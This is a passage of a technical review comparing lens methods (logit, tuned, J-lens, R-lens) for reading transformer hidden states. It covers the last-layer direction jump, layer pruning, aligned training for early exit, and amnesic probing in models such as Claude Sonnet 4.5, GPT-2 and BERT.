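If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The average keeps what a state tends to make the model say in general, and evens out the particular use that one prompt makes of it. Since later tokens count too, the lens can show a word that the model might produce only some time later. (For their main model they stopped the derivative at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier.)

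The tuned lens gets its matrix from training instead. In the two-number network, it learns to send the first-layer state of class A, (0, 1), to the final state, (3, 0). Suppose the remaining layers multiply the second coordinate by 3 and move the result to the first coordinate. The derivative is then the same matrix the tuned lens learns, and both lenses give A a probability of 0.998. Now suppose the remaining layers respond only to the sign of the second coordinate. A tiny change to the state doesn't affect the output, so the derivative is zero and the J-lens gives 0.50. The tuned lens still gives 0.998, because it was trained on the final states that the network actually produces.

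So the J-lens is less likely than the tuned lens to show content that the layer it reads hasn't computed yet, but it can also miss content that is there. In the first case, it still did the computation of the remaining layers, just as the tuned lens did.

### From noise to concepts to the next token

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They examined 25 evenly spaced layers and gave each layer's position as a percentage of the model's depth. In one test, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange" over a range of layers, although the model was not about to write that word. In the last few layers, the J-lens switched to "edly", the rest of "crookedly".

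| Depth | J-lens readings | Agreement with the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | mostly noise | almost none |
| 38–58% | concepts that are neither the input nor the next token | top tokens rarely match, but the two lenses' directions for each token grow more alike |
| 62–92% | such concepts continue | grows steadily |
| last few layers | the next token | nearly complete |

Gurnee and colleagues placed the boundaries by using CKA to compare the set of J-lens directions (one for each token in the vocabulary) between every pair of layers. They found an early block covering about a third of the network, a long middle block and a small late one. Several statistics changed at about the same depths. The lens's top token began to persist from one position to the next about 38% of the way through the network, and stopped near the end. The share of positions where the lens predicted the model's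 next token was close to zero in the early layers, rose slowly through the middle and jumped in the last few layers. They note that sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and that some models change more gradually.

These statistics all come from the J-lens, so a blank result in the first third of the layers could be a failure of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and tried to find the boundary without it. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors. They varied the proportions and measured where the hidden state lay between the states for the two unmixed countries. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the depth onward, it stayed near one country's state or the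 other's and switched abruptly between them.

This is good evidence that something in the network changes at 38% depth, where it seems to settle on one interpretation. The states in the early layers followed the mixture closely, so they already held information about both countries. For unmixed inputs, the J-lens itself began to show the country's name after only a few layers.

### How the three lenses compare

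Gurnee and colleagues also wrote six sets of prompts that required the model to work out a known intermediate concept. To give the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, for example, the model has to identify "Mars" and then get to "red". On a prompt like this, the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but only fragments of words before 58% of the depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onward, with "Mars" only at a lower rank, if at all.

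The J-lens found the intermediate concept more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets, and the logit lens was more reliable than the tuned lens. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was small on the multi-step questions and large on four other sets, including mental arithmetic and foreign-language prompts. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens's direction for the concept from the hidden state also changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction.

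The lenses ranked very differently at predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worst in most of the network, behind even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, because they want to see intermediate steps, and a lens that predicts the output tends to hide them.

Their comparison also showed that in the first third of the network, the tuned lens's trained matrix was close to the identity. Almost all of its advantage over the logit lens there came from the learned constant, which is the same for every input. This strengthens the suspicion that early guesses of very common words come from the lens rather than the layer. It also suggests that these layers don't contain the next token in a form that only needs rotating, because training should have found the rotation if they did. But the matrix starts as the identity,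 so a short training run could leave it nearly unchanged, and the result covers only the next token, not other information in these layers.

### GPT-2 and the common-word problem

An attempt to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2 produced much worse results. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. In the smallest GPT-2, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The logit lens kept the median rank between 1 and 43 at every layer, while the J-lens ranked the token in the thousands in early layers. In the next larger model, the J-lens did better at only one of 23 layers, by a negligible margin. Computing the J-lens from 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference.

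Both the replication and the original paper found the J-lens worst at next-token prediction. In the replication, it also did worse on the following five tokens, which is harder to explain because its average over later tokens should help there. But neither test measured how well the lens finds intermediate concepts. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. If GPT-2's coordinates change little between layers, a correction estimated from data may add more noise than it removes.

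The replication also found that ranks partly reflect how common a token is. GPT-2's last step adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the hidden state, and this amount has a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing it worsened the median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. A random ordering of GPT-2's vocabulary would give about 25,000. The logit lens still did better than the J-lens, but much of the success of both lenses at early layers had come from the higher scores given to common tokens.

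A J-lens cut down to the largest 1% of its entries nominally won at 7 of the 11 layers, but its top tokens were the same nine bits of filler, such as commas, across all 60 prompts. The remaining entries belonged to two of the very large coordinates that Timkey and van Schijndel had identified in GPT-2.

### How much of the gain is translation?

Anthropic asked for an outside review before publishing. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* is mostly favourable and reports a successful replication, with only 25 passages, on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model than GPT-2. It describes the J-lens as a useful but noisy approximation that will miss some concepts and produce false positives, and recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

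Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens allows for a change of directions between layers and counts effects on later tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues restricted it to the current token, it beat the logit lens only slightly on their tests. The review concludes that most of the J-lens's advantage comes from counting effects on later tokens rather than from allowing for a change of directions.

Its example is the sentence opening "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model has probably already retrieved "basketball", but "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word. A lens that reads out only the next-token prediction could miss it even if every layer used the same coordinates. The J-lens's better scores are therefore weaker evidence that the coordinates change between layers than they first appear. Some evidence remains, because the review also reports the authors' impression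 that the restricted version still gives better readings than the logit lens before the late layers.

### Reading earlier layers with the R-lens

The J-lens relies on a long chain of derivatives, one for each remaining layer, so errors can accumulate most when it reads an early layer. *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers* introduces the R-lens, which is meant to reduce these errors by changing how the derivatives pass backward through the network. The R-lens treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant. Where two signals are multiplied, it splits the credit evenly between them. For a nonlinear function inside a feed-forward block, it replaces the local slope with the function's output divided by its input.

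The last change would make the lens work for the two-number network whose later layers respond only to a sign. The slope there is zero, but the output is 3 and the input is 1, so a lens that uses their ratio, 3, gives A a probability of 0.998 again.

In real models, the R-lens often found concepts in much earlier layers than the J-lens. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only from layer 14. At "Jordan" in the basketball sentence, the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens at layer 20. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model of each type tested. The developers conclude that the early layers clearly hold such content and that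 the J-lens fails to read it.

That conclusion goes a little too far, because a linear map can look things up. Suppose "sushi" and "pizza" have input vectors e(sushi) and e(pizza), each of length 1 and at right angles to the other, and u(Japan) and u(Italy) are output directions. The matrix

M = u(Japan) e(sushi)ᵀ + u(Italy) e(pizza)ᵀ

turns e(sushi) into u(Japan), although the input vector contains nothing except the identity of the word. If later layers usually turn "sushi" into "Japan", a lens built from their responses may contain just such a table. Its reading at layer 2 would then show what the network is going to retrieve, and not that it has already done so.

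The R-lens developers also trained probes to tell apart ten items, such as ten famous athletes, and looked for the earliest layer with near-perfect accuracy. The R-lens came closer to that layer than the J-lens did, but a probe can distinguish ten athletes by their names alone. In a second test, on 30 multi-step questions, they removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the first half of the layers. Removing the R-lens's directions reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens's in all but two models. This is better evidence that the network uses these directions, though the first half of the layers extends well past the noisy third.

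A more decisive test would keep the word and change its context. If a lens shows "basketball" at "Jordan" after "Michael" but not after "the River", the layer must have combined at least two words. Comparing "sushi" with "kimono" would also help, because if the early layers have retrieved "Japan", their states for both words should share a component that the two input vectors lack.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, go further with the J++ lens. They sort each layer's hidden states into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster and combine the results with learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. They also adopt the R-lens's changes and filter out spurious tokens. The lens still uses one matrix per layer, and in their tests it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either predecessor. Some of the early noise therefore came from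 the way Gurnee and colleagues averaged. However, the filter makes any list of tokens look cleaner, regardless of what the layer represents.

So far, each of these comparisons comes from the people who built the newer lens. The blog post *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) directs readers to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for these lenses. A common set of tasks is a better basis for ranking them, but a higher score on finding known concepts would not solve the lookup problem.

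### What the blocks of layers can tell us

The number of apparent stages also depends on the lens, so any count based on one lens is provisional. In Qwen3.6-27B, CKA between layers gave four or five bands with J-lens directions but two or three with R-lens directions.

Elie's *J-space, open models* reports the familiar three blocks in Qwen3-1.7B, using J-lens directions for 4,096 common tokens. These results are exploratory because Elie is not a specialist and let an AI model run the experiments almost on its own. CKA was between 0.5 and 0.7 for two different models at the same relative depth, and about 0.997 for two separate J-lens fits of the same model.

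CKA between separately trained models is well above zero, even though nothing in their training makes them share coordinates. So high CKA within a block of layers doesn't show that those layers use the same directions.

Elie also measured how much of a small change reaches later tokens. At most a quarter of its immediate effect reached even the next token, and in the deepest layers only 3–6% did. This fits the finding that the J-lens and the logit lens converge near the output, where the J-lens has little effect on later tokens to add.

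### Neurons that write in a fixed basis

The most direct evidence for shared coordinates comes from the fixed vectors that individual neurons add to the hidden state. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the J-lens to interpret these vectors. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap then moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

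Moving a neuron's output to a later layer tests whether the two layers use the same coordinates. Suppose a neuron adds the vector w at layer 10. By layer 20, the state contains w plus whatever the layers in between added in response to it. Adding w directly at layer 20 leaves out that response. If the layers in between normally translated w into a new code that later layers use, the original w would have a different effect on those layers, or none. If w still has its usual effect, no translation was needed.

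The finding is approximate, holds for most layers, and covers only what neurons write, not what attention writes. The J-lens is also least reliable in the early layers, where there is most disagreement. Still, moving a vector intervenes on the network, so the result is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the lens than a list of tokens would be.

At first sight, this contradicts the drift that Belrose and colleagues found. But covariance records which directions vary and how strongly, not what they mean. Suppose the first coordinate represents one concept at every layer, with a variance of 4. At an early layer the second coordinate is unused, and later layers write another concept there with a variance of 16. The two covariance matrices are

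[4 0; 0 0] and [4 0; 0 16]

If we treat each matrix as a list of four numbers, the cosine between the lists is only 0.24. It is low because the later layer holds more information, even though both coordinates still have the same meaning.

The same is true of the tuned lens's transfer penalty. If the first concept usually leads later layers to add the second, the best map for the early layer will add the second concept whenever the first is present. The best map for the later layer won't, because the second concept is already there. Each map would therefore do badly on the other's layer, even if all layers used the same coordinates.

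The J-lens is also compatible with a fixed basis. In a residual network, a change to the state at one layer alters the final state at the same token by that change plus the later layers' responses to it. Those responses can make the J-lens direction for "Japan" very different from the "Japan" row of the unembedding matrix, even though adding a vector along that row still raises the score of "Japan". The later layers would then be responding to other clues, such as "sushi", without translating the concept into different coordinates.

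On present evidence, layers in most of the network seem more likely to add new content in largely stable directions than to change coordinates completely. Some of what the lenses find in early layers is probably information that later layers use to derive a concept. The question remains open for the first third of the network.

Researchers could test whether a change of coordinates explains the cosine curve's low early values by computing the curve twice, once with h(ℓ) and once with J(ℓ)h(ℓ), where J(ℓ) is a Jacobian restricted to the current token. They would subtract each layer's mean both times. If the two curves nearly coincide, a change of coordinates can't explain the low values. If the second curve starts much higher, they would still have to find out whether the Jacobian converted the early state to the final layer's coordinates or did some of the later layers' computation.

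## Whether the last layers continue the path, and how training changes it

In many language models, the last layer rotates the hidden state much more than the layers before it. The state therefore doesn't approach the final representation at an even pace, even if most layers add content in stable directions. This large rotation happens in the same part of the network where the J-lens switches to the next token. It grows during training, and a different training loss can remove it.

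### The jump at the last layer

Shibata and colleagues call their rescaled cosine, described earlier, the displacement of layer ℓ:

Ψ(ℓ) = 1 − ½(1 + cos(h(ℓ−1), h(ℓ)))

A turn of 60 degrees gives a displacement of 0.25, and a right angle gives 0.5. To compare the end of a network with the layers before it, they add up the increases in displacement from layer ℓ to the last layer L, and call the result the jump rate:

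ζ(ℓ) = 100 × Σ max(0, Ψ(k) − Ψ(k−1)), with the sum over k from ℓ to L

Decreases count as zero. ζ(L) compares the last layer only with the one before it, while ζ(L−1) and ζ(L−2) also include increases one or two layers earlier. Most displacements in the middle layers are below 0.1, so Shibata and colleagues consider a jump rate of 10 or more very large. For example, if the second-to-last layer turns the state by 26 degrees and ζ(L) is 20.6, the last layer turns it by 61 degrees.

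They measured eight models on 100 passages from LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to predict the last word of a passage:

| Model | ζ(L) | ζ(L−1) | ζ(L−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 22.2 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 13.6 | 13.5 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3.2-70B | 10.1 | 15.7 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.50 | 9.00 | 9.36 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 7.16 | 8.48 | 8.87 |
| LayerSkip-Llama-8B | 4.62 | 6.64 | 6.94 |
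| Gemma-7B | 0.48 | 12.7 | 14.8 |

The DeepSeek-7B figures can't all be right. ζ(L−2) includes everything in ζ(L), so it can't be smaller, although the three numbers would be possible in reverse order. In Gemma-7B, the jump comes one layer early, and the last layer then turns the state by about the same amount again. Phi-2 has a milder jump at its third-to-last layer. Shibata and colleagues suggest that unusual training caused these exceptions. Gemma's developers raised the share of high-quality text toward the end of training, and Phi-2's developers started from the weights of a smaller model. No experiment yet supports either explanation.

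### How the jump develops in training

The published checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo make it possible to measure ζ(L) at different points in training. In Pythia 12B, ζ(L) was 1.1 after a fifth of the training steps. It roughly doubled over each of the next three fifths, to 2.2, 4.6 and 9.1, and ended at 10.0. In OLMo 7B it rose from 4.9 to 10.3 over the same period. It also grew steadily in the 1-billion-parameter versions of both models.

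Something besides the amount of text also affects ζ(L). Shibata and colleagues trained two models of 170 million parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, one in 20,000 update steps and the other in 200,000. ζ(L) was 1.93 in the first and 7.24 in the second. Taking ten times as many steps on the same text requires batches a tenth of the size, which makes each update noisier, so either the number of steps or the noise could have caused the difference.

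### Longer vectors turn less

The angles before the jump are small partly because of geometry. In most current language models, each layer normalises a copy of the hidden state, works on the copy, and adds its result to the original, so the update doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the state. An update of length 10 at right angles to the state turns a state of length 10 by 45 degrees, but a state of length 100 by less than 6 degrees. Shibata and colleagues cite the hidden state's growth in length as a reason why researchers can remove deep layers from such models with little damage.

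To judge how small these angles are, suppose the state starts with length 1 and every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the sum so far. Layer ℓ then turns the state by arctan(1/√ℓ), which is 45 degrees at the first layer, 19 at the eighth and 14 at the sixteenth. In a 16-layer model with 1 billion parameters that Shibata and colleagues trained, the average displacements correspond to turns of 60 degrees at the first layer, 25 at the eighth, 22 at the fifteenth and 35 at the last. The middle layers turn the state a little more than they would in the hypothetical case, so their small angles alone don't show that they do less than other layers.

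The angles still matter, even though length affects them. Each layer normalises the state before using it, so later layers respond to its direction. If a layer turns the state by only 5 degrees, the next layer's input changes by only 5 degrees, however long the update was.

The state grows longer through the network, which explains why deep layers turn it less. This growth makes the jump at the last layer harder to explain, because that layer turns one of the longest states. If its update is at right angles to the state, a turn of 35 degrees requires an update 0.70 times as long as the state, compared with 0.40 times for the layer before.

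The jump is also hard to reconcile with the straight path that Jiang and colleagues assume in their theorems. If states get longer with depth, the last step along a straight path should change their direction least. The argument for a straight path relies on weight decay, but Shibata and colleagues also used weight decay, and their models moved further from this pattern during training. The theorems may still describe image classifiers better than language models.

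Shibata and colleagues attribute the jump to the middle layers contributing too little, which the last layer has to make up for. Another possibility is that the last layer can overwrite information that earlier layers have to keep. The earlier layers' outputs supply information to later layers and, through attention, to later tokens. Only the final classifier uses the last layer's output, so that layer can overwrite anything that doesn't affect the next token. This could produce the jump even if the middle layers contribute enough.

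### Removing the layers that turn the state least

If a layer barely changes the direction of the state, a network may be able to do without it. *ShortGPT* (2024) ranks layers by a score called Block Influence, which *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) writes out as

BI = 1 − average of cos(state before the layer, state after the layer)

with the average over tokens and texts. This is simply twice the average displacement. Removing the layers with the lowest scores cut a model's parameters by about 25% and kept up to about 90% of its performance. *Garbage Attention* adds a possible reason why deep layers are expendable. Attention heads that look mostly at the first token are concentrated there, and removing such heads hardly changed the results.

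Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of neighbouring layers. For every possible block of n layers, they compared the state h entering it with the state h′ leaving it:

d = (1/π) arccos(cos(h, h′))

This is the angle as a fraction of a half turn, averaged over many texts and taken at the last token, the only one whose state depends on the whole text. They had to measure across the whole block because the small turns at each layer can add up or cancel out. They then deleted the block with the smallest d and passed h straight to the layer after it. In most experiments they also "healed" the network by fine-tuning it briefly on ordinary text.

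On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, the shortened Llama-2 models' accuracy stayed nearly level until 45–55% of the layers were gone, then fell abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The fall came after removing about 35% of the layers in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models.

These deletions hurt performance on other tests from the start. The healed models' loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily with every layer removed, without the abrupt change seen on MMLU. In Llama-2-70B, accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) fell with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers store knowledge, while deeper ones are needed for reasoning. MMLU's multiple-choice format may also matter, since a badly damaged model can still answer correctly as long as it scores the right letter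 above the other three.

In most of the models, the smallest angles were in the deeper layers, but blocks that included the last layer consistently had the largest or nearly the largest angles. Gromov and colleagues therefore recommend never removing the last layer. Deleting it amounts to using the logit lens on the second-to-last layer. The final classifier then receives a state without the last layer's large change in direction, and no later layer can correct it. If a middle layer is removed instead, the last layer still makes that change.

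They also tried a simpler rule that ignores angles and deletes the n layers just before the last one. Without healing, models pruned this way quickly fell to near-chance accuracy. After healing, they did about as well as the models pruned by angle. The angle therefore predicts how much immediate damage a deletion will do, but a little fine-tuning can remove most of the difference between the two rules.

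Hinostroza and colleagues' results, described earlier, are a reason not to treat a small angle as proof that a layer is unimportant. *FinerCut* (2024) raises a separate objection, that angular distance ignores length. Length matters more for the running sum than for the final classifier, which reads a normalised state. A layer that only doubled the length of the state would score zero, but it would halve the relative size of every later update. Even so, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that Block Influence ranked layers for removal better than the layer-to-layer change in the paper's own measure.

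### Training every layer toward the same classifier

Ordinary training judges a network only by its final output. Jiang and colleagues' alternative, aligned training, applies the final classifier W to every layer and penalises each layer's errors:

loss = Σ λ(ℓ) CE(W h(ℓ), y), with λ(ℓ) = 2ℓ / (L(L + 1))

CE is the cross-entropy and y the correct class. The weights add up to one and increase with depth, so in a 12-layer network they run from 1/78 (1.3%) at the first layer to 12/78 (15.4%) at the last. Equal weights improved the early layers but made the last one worse. Even with increasing weights, most of the total weight goes to layers before the last, and previous work had found that training on such a loss alone reduces accuracy at the output. Jiang and colleagues therefore use the ordinary loss on odd-numbered steps and the aligned loss on even-numbered ones.

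A state gets a low loss only if it points toward the correct row of W. Since all layers share W, the loss pushes their states toward the same directions. In a vision transformer trained this way on ImageNet, cosine alignment with the final representation and accuracy at the intermediate layers both rose substantially.

Jiang and colleagues define a network's effective depth as the first layer at which applying the final classifier gives an accuracy of at least 1 − ε, for a small tolerance ε. (Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) use the term differently in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, for the number of layers that do meaningful computation.) On the CIFAR-10 training images, the effective depth of a 12-layer DeiT-S fell from 12 with ordinary training to about 7 with aligned training. Effective depth was larger on ImageNet, a harder task.

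In ordinary networks with 6 and 9 layers, as in the 12-layer one, accuracy rose until the last layer. The networks therefore used all their available depth for the same task, as gradual refinement predicts. This is the opposite of the tunnel that Masarczyk and colleagues found in networks without residual connections. When Jiang and colleagues cut the aligned network down to 6 or 9 layers, it was slightly more accurate than the ordinary networks of the same depth.

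As with any logit-lens reading, an effective depth of 12 doesn't mean that the classes only become separable at the last layer. Jiang and colleagues trained another network on ImageNet with a separate classifier at each layer. Its accuracy at each layer was about the same as with aligned training, but its layers were less similar to one another. Early layers can therefore classify well without their states pointing in the final direction, and sharing the classifier brings the directions together.

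The practical use of such training is early exit once the top probability is high enough. On ImageNet, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.28% | none |
| Aligned, one shared classifier | 77.96% | 1.36 times |
| Separate classifier at each layer | 78.32% | 1.42 times |

A speedup of 1.36 means that an image passed through about 8.8 of the 12 layers on average. Jiang and colleagues call the two early-exit networks comparable, though the one with separate classifiers was slightly better on both measures. But separate classifiers make a network larger, especially a language model. Jiang and colleagues calculate that separate classifiers would increase the smallest GPT-2 from 117 million to 542 million parameters.

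The aligned loss also helps when it is used to fine-tune a pretrained model. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 with it and found better predictions at intermediate layers than after ordinary fine-tuning. They also checked whether early layers lose general features when trained toward one set of labels. They trained new linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 on the layers of ImageNet networks, and these were more accurate with an aligned network than with an ordinary one, so this test showed no such loss.

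Jiang and colleagues tried rewarding cosine alignment directly by adding a penalty of 1 − cos(h(ℓ), h(L)) for each layer, but it barely improved either the cosine or the accuracy. They suspect that the penalty was poorly balanced against the main loss. The penalty also doesn't train a layer to separate the classes, whereas the aligned loss trains every layer to do so.

### Early answers with a late jump

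*LayerSkip* (2024) trains language models for early exit in a similar way, combining losses at intermediate layers with layer dropout, which skips layers at random during training. julesbelveze explains in *Why do decoder-only language models still run every token through every layer?* that the lowest layers almost always run and that the chance of skipping a layer increases with depth. The network therefore can't rely on its upper layers always running. After training, the lower layers can draft text with less computation, and the remaining layers can check it.

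Shibata and colleagues describe the classifiers in this work inconsistently. They write that LayerSkip reuses the original classifier at every layer, but elsewhere that it adds classifiers, and they say that Jiang and colleagues add a separate one to each layer. The original papers are clear that both methods use a single shared classifier. *LayerSkip* states that it adds no modules or linear layers for early exit, and separate classifiers are the alternative that Jiang and colleagues compare their method with. (Jiang and colleagues also present theirs as the first multi-exit model with one classifier, although *LayerSkip* appeared in the same year.)

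In the LayerSkip model that Shibata and colleagues tested, every layer had learned to work with the same classifier, yet the last layer still had a jump rate of 4.62. This late change of direction would be less surprising if each layer had its own classifier, because each could then use its own directions. The last layer's jump rate is lower than in every other model in their table except Gemma-7B, whose jump comes a layer earlier. The training may have reduced the jump, but they didn't test an ordinary model of the same size and type for comparison.

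A late turn can leave the predictions almost unchanged if most of it is in directions that don't affect the final classifier's output. In *Transformer LLMの内部挙動改善*, an earlier Japanese paper from the same group, Shibata, Takahashi and colleagues point out that predictions in language models converge in meaning over the layers, while the hidden states don't converge numerically. They improved convergence near the last layer with self-distillation, which trains shallower layers to imitate deeper ones.

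### Penalising the jump itself

Shibata and colleagues also tried to remove the jump with a term in the training loss that they call the jump-suppressing regulariser, or JREG:

loss = CE + λ Σ w(ℓ) Ψ(ℓ), with w = softmax(α · (1, 2, …, L))

CE is the ordinary loss, λ is 1 in the main experiments, and α controls how strongly the penalty concentrates on late layers. All layers have the same weight when α = 0, while at α = 1 the last three layers have 9%, 23% and 63% of the weight, in order. Penalising only the last layer moved the jump to the second-to-last layer, and spreading the penalty over several layers prevented this.

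They trained Llama-style models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens and averaged their scores on nine tasks. These are the results with α = 1:

| Parameters | Average score, ordinary | Average score, JREG | ζ(L), ordinary | ζ(L), JREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 47.5 | 48.5 | 7.24 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 55.8 | 56.2 | 5.42 | 0 |
| 3.4 billion | 60.2 | 60.8 | 5.21 | 0 |

The jump disappeared in all three, and the scores rose slightly. The one-point gain in the smallest model is partly luck. Over ten random seeds, the average gain was 0.41 points, and the regularised model did worse with three of the seeds. More than half of the average gain came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the ordinary model's accuracy ranged from 51% to 61% between seeds. The larger models had only one pretraining run per setting. After Shibata and colleagues fine-tuned the 3.4-billion-parameter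 models to follow instructions, GPT-4 gave the regularised one an average score of 4.67 and the other 4.28. This difference held up in five repetitions of the fine-tuning, but these don't show how much the scores would vary between pretraining runs.

There is modest evidence that the regularised models perform better, and strong evidence that a model can work without the jump. The regularised models did no worse on average, and when Shibata and colleagues stopped them at a middle layer, they predicted text better than the ordinary models did.

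The regulariser doesn't make the path even, however. These are the turns in the 1-billion-parameter model, calculated from the average displacements:

| Layer | 1 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60° | 30° | 27° | 25° | 21° | 22° | 35° |
| JREG, α = 1 | 64° | 32° | 29° | 23° | 15° | 11° | 7° |

The jump rate is zero because the turns get smaller toward the end, and the last few layers barely turn the state. Shibata and colleagues conclude that the regulariser shifts work from the last layers to the middle ones, but the middle layers turned the state only a degree or two more. In total, displacement fell by 0.15 across the last five layers and rose by 0.07 across the first eleven, with nearly half of that rise in the first layer.

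The results with α = 0 are harder to reconcile with this explanation. In the 170-million-parameter model, the even penalty reduced the displacement of layers 2 to 11 from 0.055–0.095 to 0.014–0.028, so by the paper's measure the middle layers became much more redundant. Yet the average score rose from 47.5 to 48.3, almost as much as with α = 1. This comparison uses one seed, but it suggests that if the regulariser helps, it doesn't do so by making the middle layers turn the state further. Discouraging large turns anywhere might be enough.

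The final classifier may also have changed, because training adjusts W along with the layers. Training can therefore remove a late turn either by making the state reach the old final direction earlier or by moving the rows of W toward the direction the state already has. The angles between neighbouring layers would look the same in both cases.

### What the ordinary loss leaves undetermined

Two networks that give the same outputs have the same ordinary loss, whether their hidden states approach the final state steadily or jump to it at the last layer. The path a network learns must therefore also depend on other factors, such as the architecture, weight decay, batch size or number of training steps. The thought experiment about a GPT-2 with arbitrarily rotated layers illustrated this in principle, and the regularised models are a practical example. They have the same architecture and training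 text as the ordinary models and perform about as well, but follow a differently shaped path.

A language model can predict text just as well without a jump in the last layers, so a jump in an ordinary model doesn't show that predicting text requires a separate last stage. In an aligned network, the loss trained each layer to produce the answer, so a smooth rise is equally weak evidence that networks refine their answers gradually by nature. The rise does show that a transformer can work this way, though it is somewhat less accurate on ImageNet if it also exits early.

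The stage view could still be right if the jump disappears, because stages are defined by what layers do, and the angle is only one sign of that. Lad and colleagues found suppression neurons near the output. If these neurons still dominate the end of a regularised model, the last stage remains but changes the state's direction less. If they have spread through the second half of the model, the regulariser has changed how the model divides its work between layers.

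Even in a finished network, the layers that look redundant can change substantially with the objective researchers use to identify them. Kim and colleagues (2026) found this in Llama and Qwen models, according to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026). That paper also notes that language models mostly appear redundant in their middle-to-late layers, while in vision transformers the pattern varies with architecture, training method and size. A claim about how representations approach the final layer therefore needs to specify how the network was trained as well as the measure. Training Shibata and colleagues' smallest model for ten times as many steps on the same text turned a slight jump into a pronounced one.

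## Whether the network uses what can be decoded

A linear probe or a lens reads the hidden state without changing it, so it can't show whether later layers use the information it decodes. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden state partway through the network, let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with the original.

In the network with two numbers per layer, class A has the state (1, 1) after the second layer and class B has (−1, −1), so a probe can read the class from the second coordinate alone with 100% accuracy. The third layer turns (1, 1) into (3, 0), and it could do this by tripling the first coordinate or by adding twice the second coordinate to the first. The probe's accuracy is the same in both versions. If we set the second coordinate to zero before the third layer, the tripling version still gives A a probability of 0.998, but in the adding version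 the probability falls to 0.88.

### Removing what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a method and applied it to BERT. They train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states. They then project every state onto the directions the classifier ignores. For a classifier with a single weight vector w of length 1, this means

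h′ = h − (w · h) w

A second classifier may still find the property along other directions, so the procedure repeats the training and projection until a new classifier's accuracy is within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. The model then predicts the word from the remaining representation.

Removing any set of directions can damage a model, so one control removes the same number of random directions. These are the results for BERT's final hidden states, which have 768 dimensions:

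| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
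| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Before any information was removed, word accuracy was high, at about 94%, because the model could see the word it had to predict. A probe can find where phrases start and end, but removing that information slightly improved word accuracy. The rank correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance was close to zero, but six properties are too few for this result to be conclusive.

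The figure for grammatical relations is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its word predictor. This restored accuracy to at least 92.7% for the other five properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal had evidently taken out much more than grammatical information.

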